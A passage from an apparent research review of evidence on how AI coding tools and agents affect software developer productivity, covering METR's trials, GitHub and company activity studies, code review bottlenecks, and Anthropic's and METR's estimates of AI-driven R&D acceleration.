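Sixteen people working on code they knew well are still a narrow sample. Becker and colleagues warn that their result does not rule out large time savings on small new projects, or for people working on unfamiliar code. They also cite a trial at Google that found a 21 percent speedup. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), which reports that trial, cautions that results from Google's internal tools in the summer of 2024 might not apply to other tools or later dates.

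### How fast it feels

After the trial, the developers estimated that AI had cut their time by 20 percent, but a job that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it. A developer who believed the 20 percent estimate would have thought the same job would take about 149 minutes without AI.

Outside experts made the same mistake when Becker and colleagues described the set-up to them. On average, the 34 economics experts predicted time savings of 39 percent and the 54 machine learning experts predicted 38 percent. The developers were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longest, but they misjudged the effect of AI, probably because it is much harder to observe. A developer who does a task with AI can see how long it took but not how long it would have taken without AI, and the same is true in reverse.

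Programmers can also underestimate how much AI helps them. Peng and colleagues' participants guessed that Copilot had made them 35 percent more productive, well below the measured effect. Because people err in both directions, no standard discount can correct their impressions of speed. Their impressions still tend to be more favourable than measurements. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed studies of AI coding assistants and found largely positive results in those based on opinions, but substantially more neutral and negative results among objective measurements. They also counted 187 different measures of productivity or related concepts, which makes the studies hard to compare.

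Knowing about the problem may make people more cautious. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group for how much AI had increased the value of their work, possibly because they had the earlier trial in mind.

### METR's repeat, from August 2025

METR started a second trial in August 2025, when open-source developers were taking up agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) published the results the following February in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, and explained why they distrusted them. The trial had 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial, tasks took 18 percent less time when AI was allowed, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller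 and newer ones. Their tasks took 4 percent less time when AI was allowed, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more.

Both intervals include zero, so neither group's result alone establishes that AI saved time. The change from 19 percent more time to 18 percent less also does not show that AI's effect improved by 37 points, because six of the original developers did not return and the intervals for those two estimates overlap. In a progress report that month, METR (2026) still concluded that recent models were speeding developers up materially. It based this partly on what participants said and on which people and tasks were missing from the data.

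Some developers would not join because they might have to do half their tasks without AI. When METR asked those who did join, 30 to 50 percent said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One participant said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take twenty. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so people had less reason to put up with the inconvenience.

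Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI shortens six of them to nine hours each and the other four to two hours each.

| Tasks the developer submits | Hours by hand | Hours with AI | Measured saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 100 | 62 | 38% |
| The six ordinary tasks and two of the best | 80 | 58 | 28% |
| The six ordinary tasks only | 60 | 54 | 10% |

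Random assignment cannot correct this selection effect, because it only balances the tasks that the developer submits. It also cannot correct for the keenest users of AI staying out of the trial.

The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, looked for signs of this in METR's published data. Across the whole sample, AI reduced the time taken by about 6 percent. The reduction was 12 percent on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5 percent on the rest. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled the most favourable cases in the data, which raised the estimated saving to roughly 20 percent. This estimate is rough and could easily be too low, since the tasks people refused to submit may have been better suited to AI than any they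 did submit.

In METR's study, some developers did not finish tasks they were randomly assigned to do without AI, and one developer finished none of these. If the unfinished tasks were the slow ones, the measured average time without AI was too low, and AI appeared to save less time than it did.

The other problem was that people ran several agents at once. A developer might spend ten minutes instructing an agent, work on something else for 100 minutes while it runs, and spend ten minutes checking the result. If the same job takes two hours by hand, AI appears to have saved nothing when the developer records the full two hours, but 83 percent of the time when the developer records only the 20 minutes of attention. METR's participants found it hard to say which was right. For an employer who pays by the hour, the developer's attention is the cost that matters, at least if the work done in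 the meantime was useful.

METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true effect for these developers. That is plausible, because most of the known problems would make the effect look smaller than it is. But the lower bound might itself be zero, so it gives little idea of the size of the effect. The tools have also improved a great deal since, as the growth in time horizons shows.

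### The next person to work on the code

In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested whether code written with an AI assistant takes longer to change later, which would reduce the value of the time saved in writing it. The experiment began in late 2024 and had 151 participants, 95 percent of them professional developers. In the first phase, people added a feature to a web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. The assistant cut the median time by 30.7 percent. In the second phase, new participants each extended one of these solutions, assigned at random, without AI.

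The programmers were slightly quicker at changing code that AI had helped to write, but the difference was not statistically significant. That code also scored slightly higher on an automatic measure of quality, and this difference was significant when the original author regularly used AI. The trial therefore does not support the fear that AI makes code harder for others to work on, although it could have missed a small effect in either direction. It also involved only one round of changes. Borg and colleagues worry that code will become bloated because it is so easy to produce, which might take years to show up. Their participants used autocomplete and chatbots, and none handed the whole task to an agent.

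Agents also raise the question of whether their users understand their own code. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a small browser game. They compared an agent that edited the students' files with a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. Students with the agent finished sooner and more accurately, but scored much lower on questions about the code they had just submitted. Everyone then had to add features using only the chatbot. The agent group did slightly better, but only because they started with better code, and they did worse once Balepur and colleagues adjusted for this.

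Professionals who use AI while learning something new may understand it less well without working much faster. PPC Land reports that Anthropic ran a randomised trial in which 52 software engineers had to learn an unfamiliar Python library. Those with AI finished only slightly faster and scored 50 percent on a quiz about the library afterwards, compared with 67 percent for those who worked by hand.

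These findings are compatible with Borg and colleagues' result. In their second phase, everybody was new to the code, so nobody had an author's understanding to lose. In most companies, the person who wrote a piece of code is also the first asked to fix it. If that person no longer knows how it works, *v* rises for later changes, even though the code is as good as before. This will matter less to a firm that expects agents to do the fixing too.

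### Trials when almost everyone uses agents

There appears to be no published randomised trial of how much the agents of 2026 speed up professional programmers. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (May 2026) said that the experiments in this literature had all tested autocomplete or chat tools. That is slightly overstated, since METR's developers had an agent in Cursor, but even METR's repeat study mostly covers tools from late 2025. Balepur and colleagues' study appeared in July 2026 but used the older GPT-4.1.

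A much larger trial has taken place, but its registry entry, dated 10 August 2026, lists no results. Bennett and colleagues (2026) at Stanford University randomised 6,806 employees of an Indian IT services company for *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, and expected about 5,000 to attend. On a single day in August, participants had seven hours for 14 programming tasks. Some had no AI, some had GitHub Copilot with Claude Haiku, a smaller model, and some could also use the stronger Sonnet and Opus models. The company had already removed everyone's usual AI tools without notice. Everyone got the same tasks, so participants could not keep the best ones for themselves.

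The design is also relevant to whether programming can become a commodity. Half of each person's tasks came with exact specifications. The other half came as transcripts of interviews in which a non-technical colleague explained what was needed, so the participant had to work out the specification. If AI helps much less with the transcripts, specifying the work is still a bottleneck. The same models also attempted every task alone, which will show how much a person adds. That comparison will probably overstate how much people add, because Bennett and colleagues dropped any task that the strongest model solved on its first attempt, and a person is least likely to add anything to routine work of that kind.

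An experiment this short cannot include code review by colleagues, or the discovery six months later that a feature doesn't work. Longer trials need people who will go without AI for months, and one way to find them is to recruit people who have not started using it. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports a trial that did this with researchers instead of programmers. The 400 researchers randomly chosen to receive Claude Code started 14 percent more projects than a control group but did not produce more papers. Programmers who have not started using AI are becoming rare, and those who remain may have the least to gain from it.

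METR is considering shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay, and a return to fixed tasks. Both would give developers less opportunity to hold tasks back, but fixed tasks would lose much of the realism that made its first trial valuable. Assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI would stop people from withholding individual tasks, but it would make recruitment harder because half the volunteers would have to give up AI completely.

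Experiments are easier to run when nobody has to give up AI. A company could randomly assign teams a cheaper or a more expensive model and compare the cost of the work they accept. It could also send some of its agents' low-risk pull requests through full human review and others through automatic checks alone, then count the faults over the following months. The second experiment would measure what the reviewer contributes. That matters more for the price of programming than another comparison of people with and without AI, because the cost of review limits how far the price can fall.

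Such trials could not measure AI's total effect on software production, because every team in them would have AI. To measure that effect, researchers increasingly have to use activity records like those of Demirer and colleagues, in which developers chose when to start using AI.

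## Activity records of software teams using AI

Commits, pull requests and releases leave dated records, and so do many uses of an AI tool. Researchers can therefore follow thousands of programmers for years without asking anyone to give up AI. They compare the change in adopters' output with the change among similar programmers who had not adopted AI, rather than assigning AI use at random. If adopters go from 10 pull requests a month to 15 while the others go from 10 to 12, the estimated effect of AI is three pull requests a month. The estimate is right only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without AI.

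### More code, but few more releases

Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub between 2022 and early 2026. They dated each developer's first use of AI from Microsoft's Copilot records and from traces in public projects, such as the instruction file that Claude Code reads when it starts. They then matched each adopter with a developer who had opened a pull request at the same point in the previous year. They chose active developers because people often try a new tool during a busy spell, and used the previous year because developers who show no sign of AI use may be using it privately.

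After about five months, developers with autocomplete made 36 percent more commits. Interactive agents added 109 percent, and commits written by autonomous agents added another 34 percent, which makes a cumulative gain of about 180 percent. The gains shrink towards the end of the production process:

| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents' own work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% |
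| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Agents cannot publish them |

The combined effect of all the generations of AI tools is about 50 percent more projects and 30 percent more releases. For interactive agents, less than a fifth of the gain in commits carried through to releases. For lines of code the share was under 3 percent, but agents write wordier code than people do, so the line count exaggerates how much work they add.

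Developers might adopt AI because they are about to be busy, which would make the tool look more effective than it is. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two products without AI. Subscribers to GitHub Pro showed no lasting gain in commits. Users of Docker, a tool for packaging software, showed a gain of 23 percent, some of which Docker may have caused. Subtracting all 23 points would still leave most of the gain from interactive agents.

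The release figures are less reliable than the commit figures. They cover only developers who had published a release in the 11 weeks before adopting an agent, about 2,800 of the 17,300 Claude Code users. They exclude anyone who published a first program with an agent's help. The gain also varied by tool, from close to zero for users of OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's interactive agent to 29 percent for Claude Code users. This may be because the tools differ, or because Claude Code attracted people who were better at using agents.

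### What the elasticity of 0.25 measures

Demirer and colleagues estimate the elasticity of substitution from the autocomplete results alone, because autocomplete's gains had to pass through human work at every stage after writing lines of code. They assume that each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort according to the constant-elasticity formula, with the same elasticity and weight at every stage. The best fit is an elasticity of 0.25 and a weight of three quarters on the previous stage's output.

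With those values, 228 percent more lines of code should produce 54 percent more files, 30 percent more commits, 19 percent more pull requests, 13 percent more projects and 9 percent more releases. These figures are close to the measured increases. The formula also implies that even unlimited lines of code would raise releases by only about 9 percent, which would mean that autocomplete had already delivered nearly all the gain in releases possible from writing code faster.

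Interactive agents increased releases by 20 percent, twice that limit, so they must have helped with later stages too. The formula also predicts far smaller gains in files, commits and pull requests than these agents produced. An elasticity of 0.25 therefore means that extra code is a poor substitute for the human work that comes after it. Whether that labour becomes a commodity depends on how well AI can substitute for the people doing it, which the elasticity does not measure.

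### New apps and their users

A release has little value if nobody uses it, so Demirer and colleagues also tracked four app marketplaces. Between 30,000 and 50,000 new iPhone apps appeared each month from 2023 to early 2025, rising to about 100,000 by April 2026. New Chrome browser extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. New apps on Google Play fell over a long period to about 42,000 in January 2025, then recovered to about 60,000. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no acceleration.

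Total use of new iPhone apps, Android apps and Chrome extensions did not rise. The researchers measured use by adding up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months. The totals for iPhone and Android apps were roughly the same in 2025 as in 2024, and those for Chrome extensions kept falling. The share of new iPhone apps that got fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79 to 86 percent.

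Demirer and colleagues conclude that the extra apps did not benefit users, even by better suiting their needs, but the figures do not support so strong a claim. The share of iPhone apps that reached ten ratings fell from 21 to 14 percent, but if the number of new apps doubled, the number that reached ten ratings still rose by a third. Some users may have found an app they preferred without using their phones more.

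Many of the extra apps may be poor or unfinished, or they may be as good as earlier ones but compete for the same limited attention. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations. The results are also a weak test of whether people buy more software when it is cheaper, because many apps were already free. They don't cover internal business software, for which Narayanan and Kapoor expect the most demand.

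### Inside companies

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used records from 718 companies that monitor their engineering work through a service called Jellyfish. The records run from January 2021 to March 2026 and include finished tasks as well as code. They compared companies that had adopted AI with those that adopted it later or not at all. They argue that the timing of adoption depended largely on how long security checks and legal approval took, which should have little to do with how fast a company was growing.

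After companies adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30 percent, commits by 20 percent and pull requests by 23 percent. Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting the issues and larger projects that teams completed. They found no significant increase and could rule out one of more than 12 percent. Using a model that predicts how long an issue should take, they also found no sign that teams were putting more work into each issue instead. Finished work could still have risen by a useful amount, such as 10 percent, which would be a third of the rise in lines of code.

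After companies adopted agents, reviews took longer, drew more comments and led to revisions more often. This is more direct evidence of a review bottleneck than the GitHub study provides, which infers bottlenecks from shrinking gains. Chen and Stratton also found no significant change in employment. They could rule out a fall of more than 2.9 percent in total staff, but for engineers they could rule out only a fall of more than 13.8 percent.

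*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studies the introduction at Microsoft, in January 2026, of Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, which engineers direct by typing commands, without opening a code editor. The researchers took engineers who used either agent in the first full week of January and estimated how many pull requests they would have merged without the agents, based on colleagues who never used one. Over the next four months, the early adopters merged 24 percent more pull requests than estimated (95 percent interval, 14.5 to 33.7 percent). As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis as if the agents had arrived in October 2025 and, as expected, found no effect.

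The same engineers merged 15 percent more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks when they did not use one, and 50 percent more in weeks with five or more days of use. Part of the difference may be because people use agents most when they have a lot of simple coding to do. Murphy-Hill and colleagues also found that Copilot CLI users gained about twice as much as Claude Code users. Their employer, Microsoft, owns GitHub and sells Copilot, which is a reason for caution about this result.

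### An order to double output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) draws on the records of a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company paid for the tools and did not limit their use. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, so the company reached its target in the tenth month.

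He and colleagues estimated how much of this came from AI by comparing the change in each developer's output after first using it with the change among coworkers whose use stayed the same in those months. Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer started using AI. It was higher among those who had used AI more, and at the level of use in April 2026 the total gain was about 46 percent. The rest of the doubling occurred across all developers at about the same time. It might also have come from AI, for example through better automatic review, so He and colleagues estimate that AI raised output to between about 1.5 and 2.09 times its old level.

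Even the lower figure is uncertain. Two statistical methods that compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted gave average gains of about 14 and 18 percent, neither statistically significant at the 5 percent level. He and colleagues think these methods wrongly attribute some of AI's growing effect to the passage of time. Productive developers may also use AI more, which would make practice with it look more valuable than it is.

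The developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting up their work. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the numbers of new features and bug fixes rose at least as fast as the total. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. The April spending works out to about $61 for each extra pull request if AI raised output by 46 percent, or about $37 if AI caused the whole doubling. If a developer earned $10,000 a month, pay and Claude Code together would come to about $245 per pull request, compared with $472 in pay alone before the order. Claude Code would make up only 8 percent of the new cost, so the cost would still depend mainly on the developer's pay.

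### Why the estimates differ

| Setting | Who counts as an adopter | Comparison group | Gain with agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public GitHub projects | Developers with a recorded first use | Similar developers a year earlier | Pull requests +65%, releases +20% (interactive agents) |
| 718 companies | Everyone at a company that has adopted agents | Companies that adopted later or never | Pull requests +23%, finished work at most +12% |
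| Microsoft | Engineers who used an agent in the first full week of January | Colleagues who never used one | Merged pull requests +24% |
| Company told to double output | Developers from their first recorded use of AI | Their own earlier output, and colleagues whose use did not change | Pull requests +12% at first, +46% with later use |

Most of the gap between 180 percent and 24 percent comes from the studies using different measures. The table's estimates for pull requests range from 12 to 65 percent.

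The GitHub figures are also averages of each person's percentage gain, which gives people who rarely code as much weight as full-time programmers. If one developer goes from 2 commits a week to 6 and another from 50 to 60, the average gain is 110 percent, but their combined commits rise only 27 percent. In Demirer and colleagues' data, interactive agents raised commits by 217 percent among the least active quarter of developers and by 62 percent among the most active.

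Company-wide figures understate AI's effect on the people who use it, because they include staff who never do. Cui and colleagues had to correct for the same problem in the Copilot trials. But the company-wide figure is more useful to an employer deciding how many people to hire.

An agent's measured effect also depends on which tools people had before. At Microsoft, everyone already had Copilot in their code editor, so the 24 percent is what an agent added on top of that. Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, found that commits in open-source projects rose by 36 percent where agents were the first visible AI tool, but by only 3 percent where the team had already used AI editors, a change too small to distinguish from zero.

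The age of the code may explain some of the remaining disagreement between studies, including METR's first trial. A study by He and colleagues found a gain of 44 percent in projects begun since 2022 and a statistically insignificant 12 percent in older ones. METR's developers, who were slower with AI, worked on large, mature projects.

Researchers also disagree about why gains grow over time. Demirer and colleagues credit better models, because the gains of early Claude Code users jumped after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. A study by He and colleagues found no extra gain for AI users after that release, but it did find a steady association between gains and accumulated use. Its test of the release was weak because few of the company's developers still worked without AI by then. The cause matters for pay because, if gains come from practice, experienced users have a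 skill to sell, whereas a better model is available to all their competitors on the day it comes out.

None of these methods fully corrects for the fact that adopters chose to use AI. In the company that He and colleagues studied, early adopters had been far more productive than their coworkers before they used AI. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) takes a more promising approach, using the dates on which companies' GitHub contracts came up for review. Those dates affect when a company gets AI tools but should have little to do with how enthusiastic its engineers are about them.

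### What a pull request leaves out

A pull request can be a one-word correction or a new payment system. Jellyfish turned on automated review for 18 engineers and reported that the number of their pull requests more than doubled, although they did not write more code. The test was small and Jellyfish sells such measurements, but it shows that the count can rise this much without any more programming being done.

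Quality is even harder to judge from the records. Agarwal and colleagues ran an automatic checker on open-source projects and found about 18 percent more warnings after teams adopted agents. A score for how difficult the code is to follow rose by about 39 percent. Both increases are adjusted for project size, and they appeared even in teams that gained almost no speed. Agents may not have caused all of the rise in the difficulty score, because it had already begun to diverge from the comparison group in some months before adoption.

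Teams may be able to limit the damage by writing instructions for their AI tools. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) compares teams that store such instructions alongside the code with teams that do not. Both groups made about 30 percent more commits after adopting agents, but the difficulty score rose by 27 percent in teams with written instructions and 53 percent in teams without them. Teams that write instructions are probably more careful in other ways too, so the instructions may not explain the whole difference.

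Borg and colleagues found AI-assisted code no harder to change, but they tested a single round of changes, while the project records cover months, so the two findings do not necessarily conflict. An automatic score is also only a guess at how much work the next change will take. If agents make that change too, code that is hard for people to follow may cost the owner less than it used to.

### Programmers working in unfamiliar languages

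Most programmers work in a few languages because each takes time to learn, so a company that needs a different language usually has to find someone who knows it. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* examines whether AI agents weaken this barrier. It covers 5,346 GitHub developers, compares those who had started using Claude Code with those who started later, and identifies the language of every file they changed.

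Developers used an average of 0.9 programming languages before adopting Claude Code. In the month they adopted it, they used 2.5 more than expected. About 1.2 of these were languages they had not used earlier in the period covered. Specialists, who had previously worked in few languages, started using two to three times as many new ones as equally active developers with a broader range.

Some of this increase is just more activity, since an average below one means many developers had months with no code. Some developers may also have installed Claude Code because they had already decided to start a project in a new language. About two thirds of the increase remained after the study excluded commits that named Claude as a co-author, but developers can also submit an agent's code under their own names. The study measures what people produced, so it cannot show that they learned the languages.

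If a Python programmer can use an AI agent to deliver a working program in Rust, an employer may not mind that the programmer couldn't have written it alone, and Rust specialists face more competition. The programmer still has to specify the program and notice when it is wrong, which is harder in an unfamiliar language. So agents may reduce the pay premium for knowing a language sooner than the premium for good judgement about software.

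Similar signs appear within companies. He and his colleagues found no significant difference in gains between junior engineers and more senior ones, while managers, many of whom had written little code, increased their output by about 86 percent. More people can now do a given programming task. That makes programmers more interchangeable, which can hold down pay even where a machine cannot yet do the job alone.

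### Whether automated review removes the bottleneck

At the company that set out to double output, the total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to deal with. The company responded mainly by giving more of the work to machines:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
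|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

Because the total number of pull requests had tripled, the number that received a human comment still grew by roughly two thirds. But a large share of the new code was merged after an approval without comment, or without any person looking at it. Late in the period, the company began to merge some changes with only automatic approval.

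He and his colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These checks would miss a security hole that nobody has found yet, or a design that makes later work harder. Where people did review AI-written code, it took about 20 percent longer to get from first review to merging than other code of similar size.

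In the formula for the cost of an accepted result, (*a* + *v*) / *p*, the company reduced *v*, the cost of review. Automated reviewers may catch as many problems as people did, in which case one of the main obstacles to commoditised programming is disappearing. Or the company may have accepted less checking, which would put its code in what Catalini and colleagues call the "runaway risk" zone, where work is cheap to automate but too costly to check. Stable reversal rates are some evidence for the first explanation, but do not settle it.

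Elsewhere, review still appears to be slowing teams down. Chen and Stratton's records, which run until March 2026, show longer reviews after companies adopted agents. Salesforce's *Scaling Code Reviews* reports that pull requests took longer to complete even as engineers wrote code faster, which led the company to rebuild its review system around AI. Boonstra (2026), in *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?*, describes a team at Google whose bottleneck moved from writing code to reviewing and integrating it. Both companies sell AI products, but neither has an obvious reason to exaggerate this problem.

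Faster review would help these teams, but it would do less for people who build phone apps alone, because they don't have to wait for colleagues to approve their code. The number of new iPhone apps has roughly doubled without any increase in their total use, so many of these developers have too few users, and an agent that reviews code cannot bring them more.

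## What companies and workers report

Activity records show what code a team merged, but rarely why its employer cut staff or which projects nobody would have started without AI. To learn these things, researchers rely on what companies and workers report about themselves. These reports cover work that outsiders cannot observe, but the people making them usually stand to gain or lose from what they say.

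### Anthropic's account of its own work

Anthropic, which sells Claude and uses it to build later versions, makes the boldest claims. In the prospectus for its planned stock market listing, the company says Claude writes 90 percent of its code, according to LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). Infobae's October report on the prospectus put the share at over 90 percent for September 2026, and added that engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

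Both numbers have grown quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, put Claude's share of merged code at over 80 percent in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. Code merged per engineer in the second quarter was eight times the 2024 level, which Anthropic called "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. If the later figure uses the same method, code per engineer then rose more than fivefold in one quarter.

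The two figures in the prospectus are also hard to reconcile. If an engineer's code grew 45-fold and Claude wrote nine tenths of it, the remaining tenth would be 4.5 times everything that engineer produced in 2024. That remainder probably includes code that other software generates automatically, or that Claude wrote without the company's records crediting it, since people are unlikely to have started typing several times as much. Anthropic acknowledged that its June count had both problems. Claude's share of the code is also a poor guide to its share of the job, because an engineer can work full-time specifying and reviewing code even if Claude writes every line.

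In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a broader measure, by which Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. "Led" means that Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and messages and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff did the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how automated they were, rating none as fully autonomous.

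Claude was therefore grading itself, and Hong found in Epoch AI's tests that models tend to prefer their own output. The jump from 1 to 26 percent may also exaggerate the change. Claude was already at least a collaborator in over 90 percent of the work by August, so a modest improvement could have moved many tasks from "collaborates" to "leads" at about the same time.

Anthropic's staff also report large gains. In August 2025, 132 engineers and researchers reported being about 50 percent more productive with Claude, according to The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity*. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 research staff was that they produced four times as much as they would without any AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because METR's trials had shown that people judge their own speed badly.

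### What METR found inside the company

METR checked some of this by spending eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026, where its staff interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing and staffing. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the results in detail.

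The main public evidence is an index of test scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other ways of analysing the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR tentatively guesses that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. If so, AI on its own raised the pace of progress to about 1.8 times its earlier level. Meanwhile, by Anthropic's count, code per engineer had risen 45-fold. The gap between the two increases is similar to the one between commits and releases on GitHub, though some gap is expected because progress also depends on computing and ideas.

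METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it. METR also relies on AI companies for access, and one member of its team received a job offer from Anthropic during the period and declined it. On the other hand, METR does not seem to have found what it hoped to find. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

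Anthropic sells AI, which gives it a reason to exaggerate what AI can do, but it also publishes risk reports, where a large speed-up is bad news. In August it publicly estimated that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below twofold and it thought a figure above twofold was plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the company's own indicators. METR judged in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's July models might already have crossed its early-warning threshold.

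Anthropic's earlier risk report, from February, had a similar problem. METR (2026) found in May that the report's staff survey was too small and too poorly framed to provide much evidence about risk, and that the company had counted a missing answer as a no. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because other evidence supported that conclusion.

### From more code to more research

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried in July 2026 to work out what Anthropic's eightfold increase in code implied about research. Kwa assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, that a new line of code is worth as much as an old one, that AI speeds up nothing except coding, and that researchers divide their time sensibly. Let *M* be the growth in code and *β* the share of time that coding used to take. In the simplest model, where the elasticity of substitution between coding and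 other work is 1, a researcher's output grows by a factor of

*U* = *M*^*β*

With *M* at 8 and *β* at one half, this is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

The result hardly changes with other elasticities. If coding and other work are complements, researchers shift time away from coding as it gets faster. They could then have produced eight times the code only by becoming about 23 times as fast at it (with an elasticity of 0.5), which frees many hours for everything else. If the two are substitutes, researchers spend more of the day coding, so a smaller gain in speed explains the same amount of code. These effects nearly cancel out for an eightfold increase, but only by mathematical coincidence. Putting the later 45-fold figure into Kwa's formulas gives a much wider range:

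| Elasticity between coding and other work | Researcher output if code grows 8-fold | Researcher output if code grows 45-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.75 times | 3.7 times |
| 1 | 2.83 times | 6.7 times |
| 2 | 2.91 times | 12.2 times |

Kwa thinks elasticities below 0.5 are implausible. At 0.3, researchers would have to code 114 times as fast as before and spend only 3.5 percent of their time on it. Demirer and colleagues estimated 0.25 for the stages of software production on GitHub. Both could be right, because they measured different things. Another explanation is that much of Anthropic's extra code is worth less than the old code was.

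Kwa gives several reasons why counting lines of code may overstate the gain in research output. In METR's first trial, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, though the estimate is very uncertain. If Anthropic's code is padded to the same degree, the gain in research output falls to a factor of about two. People also use AI to write things they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a tool that draws a map of a project's tasks. And they may write more code than is useful because writing it has become fun. Kwa estimates a gain of a factor of about 2.5, after allowing for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code.

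Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. Nate Rush, who worked on METR's trials, accepts that a twofold gain is plausible but objects to concluding so much from a single measure. Rush argues that if AI makes code 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold. On Kwa's simplest formula, output would then have grown only about 1.6-fold. A reader of Kwa's note reported that agents let their team test more product ideas at lower cost, but the team found good ones about as often as before.

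A gain for researchers would speed up AI development by a smaller factor, because development also needs computing power. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, under which a 2.8-fold gain for researchers makes AI development about 1.8 times as fast. METR's later estimates imply a similar speedup, but both ranges are so wide that the agreement may be luck.

### An estimate from OpenAI's public code

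OpenAI develops its coding agent, Codex, in a public repository, so outsiders can examine the work without relying on the company's account. Epoch AI used three AI models to estimate how long each of 7,524 merged pull requests would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. It then added up the hours for each day on which any of 41 core contributors worked. In the second quarter of 2026, 8 percent of those days had more than 24 hours of estimated work, up from 2 percent a year earlier.

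The earlier figure represents only two days out of 101. In the second half of 2025 the share was 1 percent or less, so nearly all the growth came in 2026. About three quarters of days in the latest quarter still contained less than 12 hours' worth of work. The estimates are also rough. For a typical pull request, the highest of the three models' estimates was 2.5 times the lowest, and Epoch AI had to use commit dates to infer when people did the work. Someone who worked on a change all week and committed it on Friday would appear to have done all the work on Friday.

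Epoch AI describes its results as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently. METR (2026) had earlier applied a similar method to 5,305 records of its own staff using Claude Code. Its estimates for seven people ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times faster on tasks where they used the tool. Time savings on tasks that people chose to give to AI may not extend to the rest of their work.

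### Reports from buyers and workers

Companies that buy AI tools have less reason than Anthropic to praise them, but a manager who has spent money on AI probably wants to show that it worked. Vilas Boas, Pinto and colleagues (2026) describe a project at the Brazilian bank Itaú Unibanco, where most of them work, in *One Developer Is All You Need*. The bank had planned for four people to spend 18 weeks building a digital signature system. One engineer with four AI agents finished it in nine weeks, using an eighth of the planned labour.

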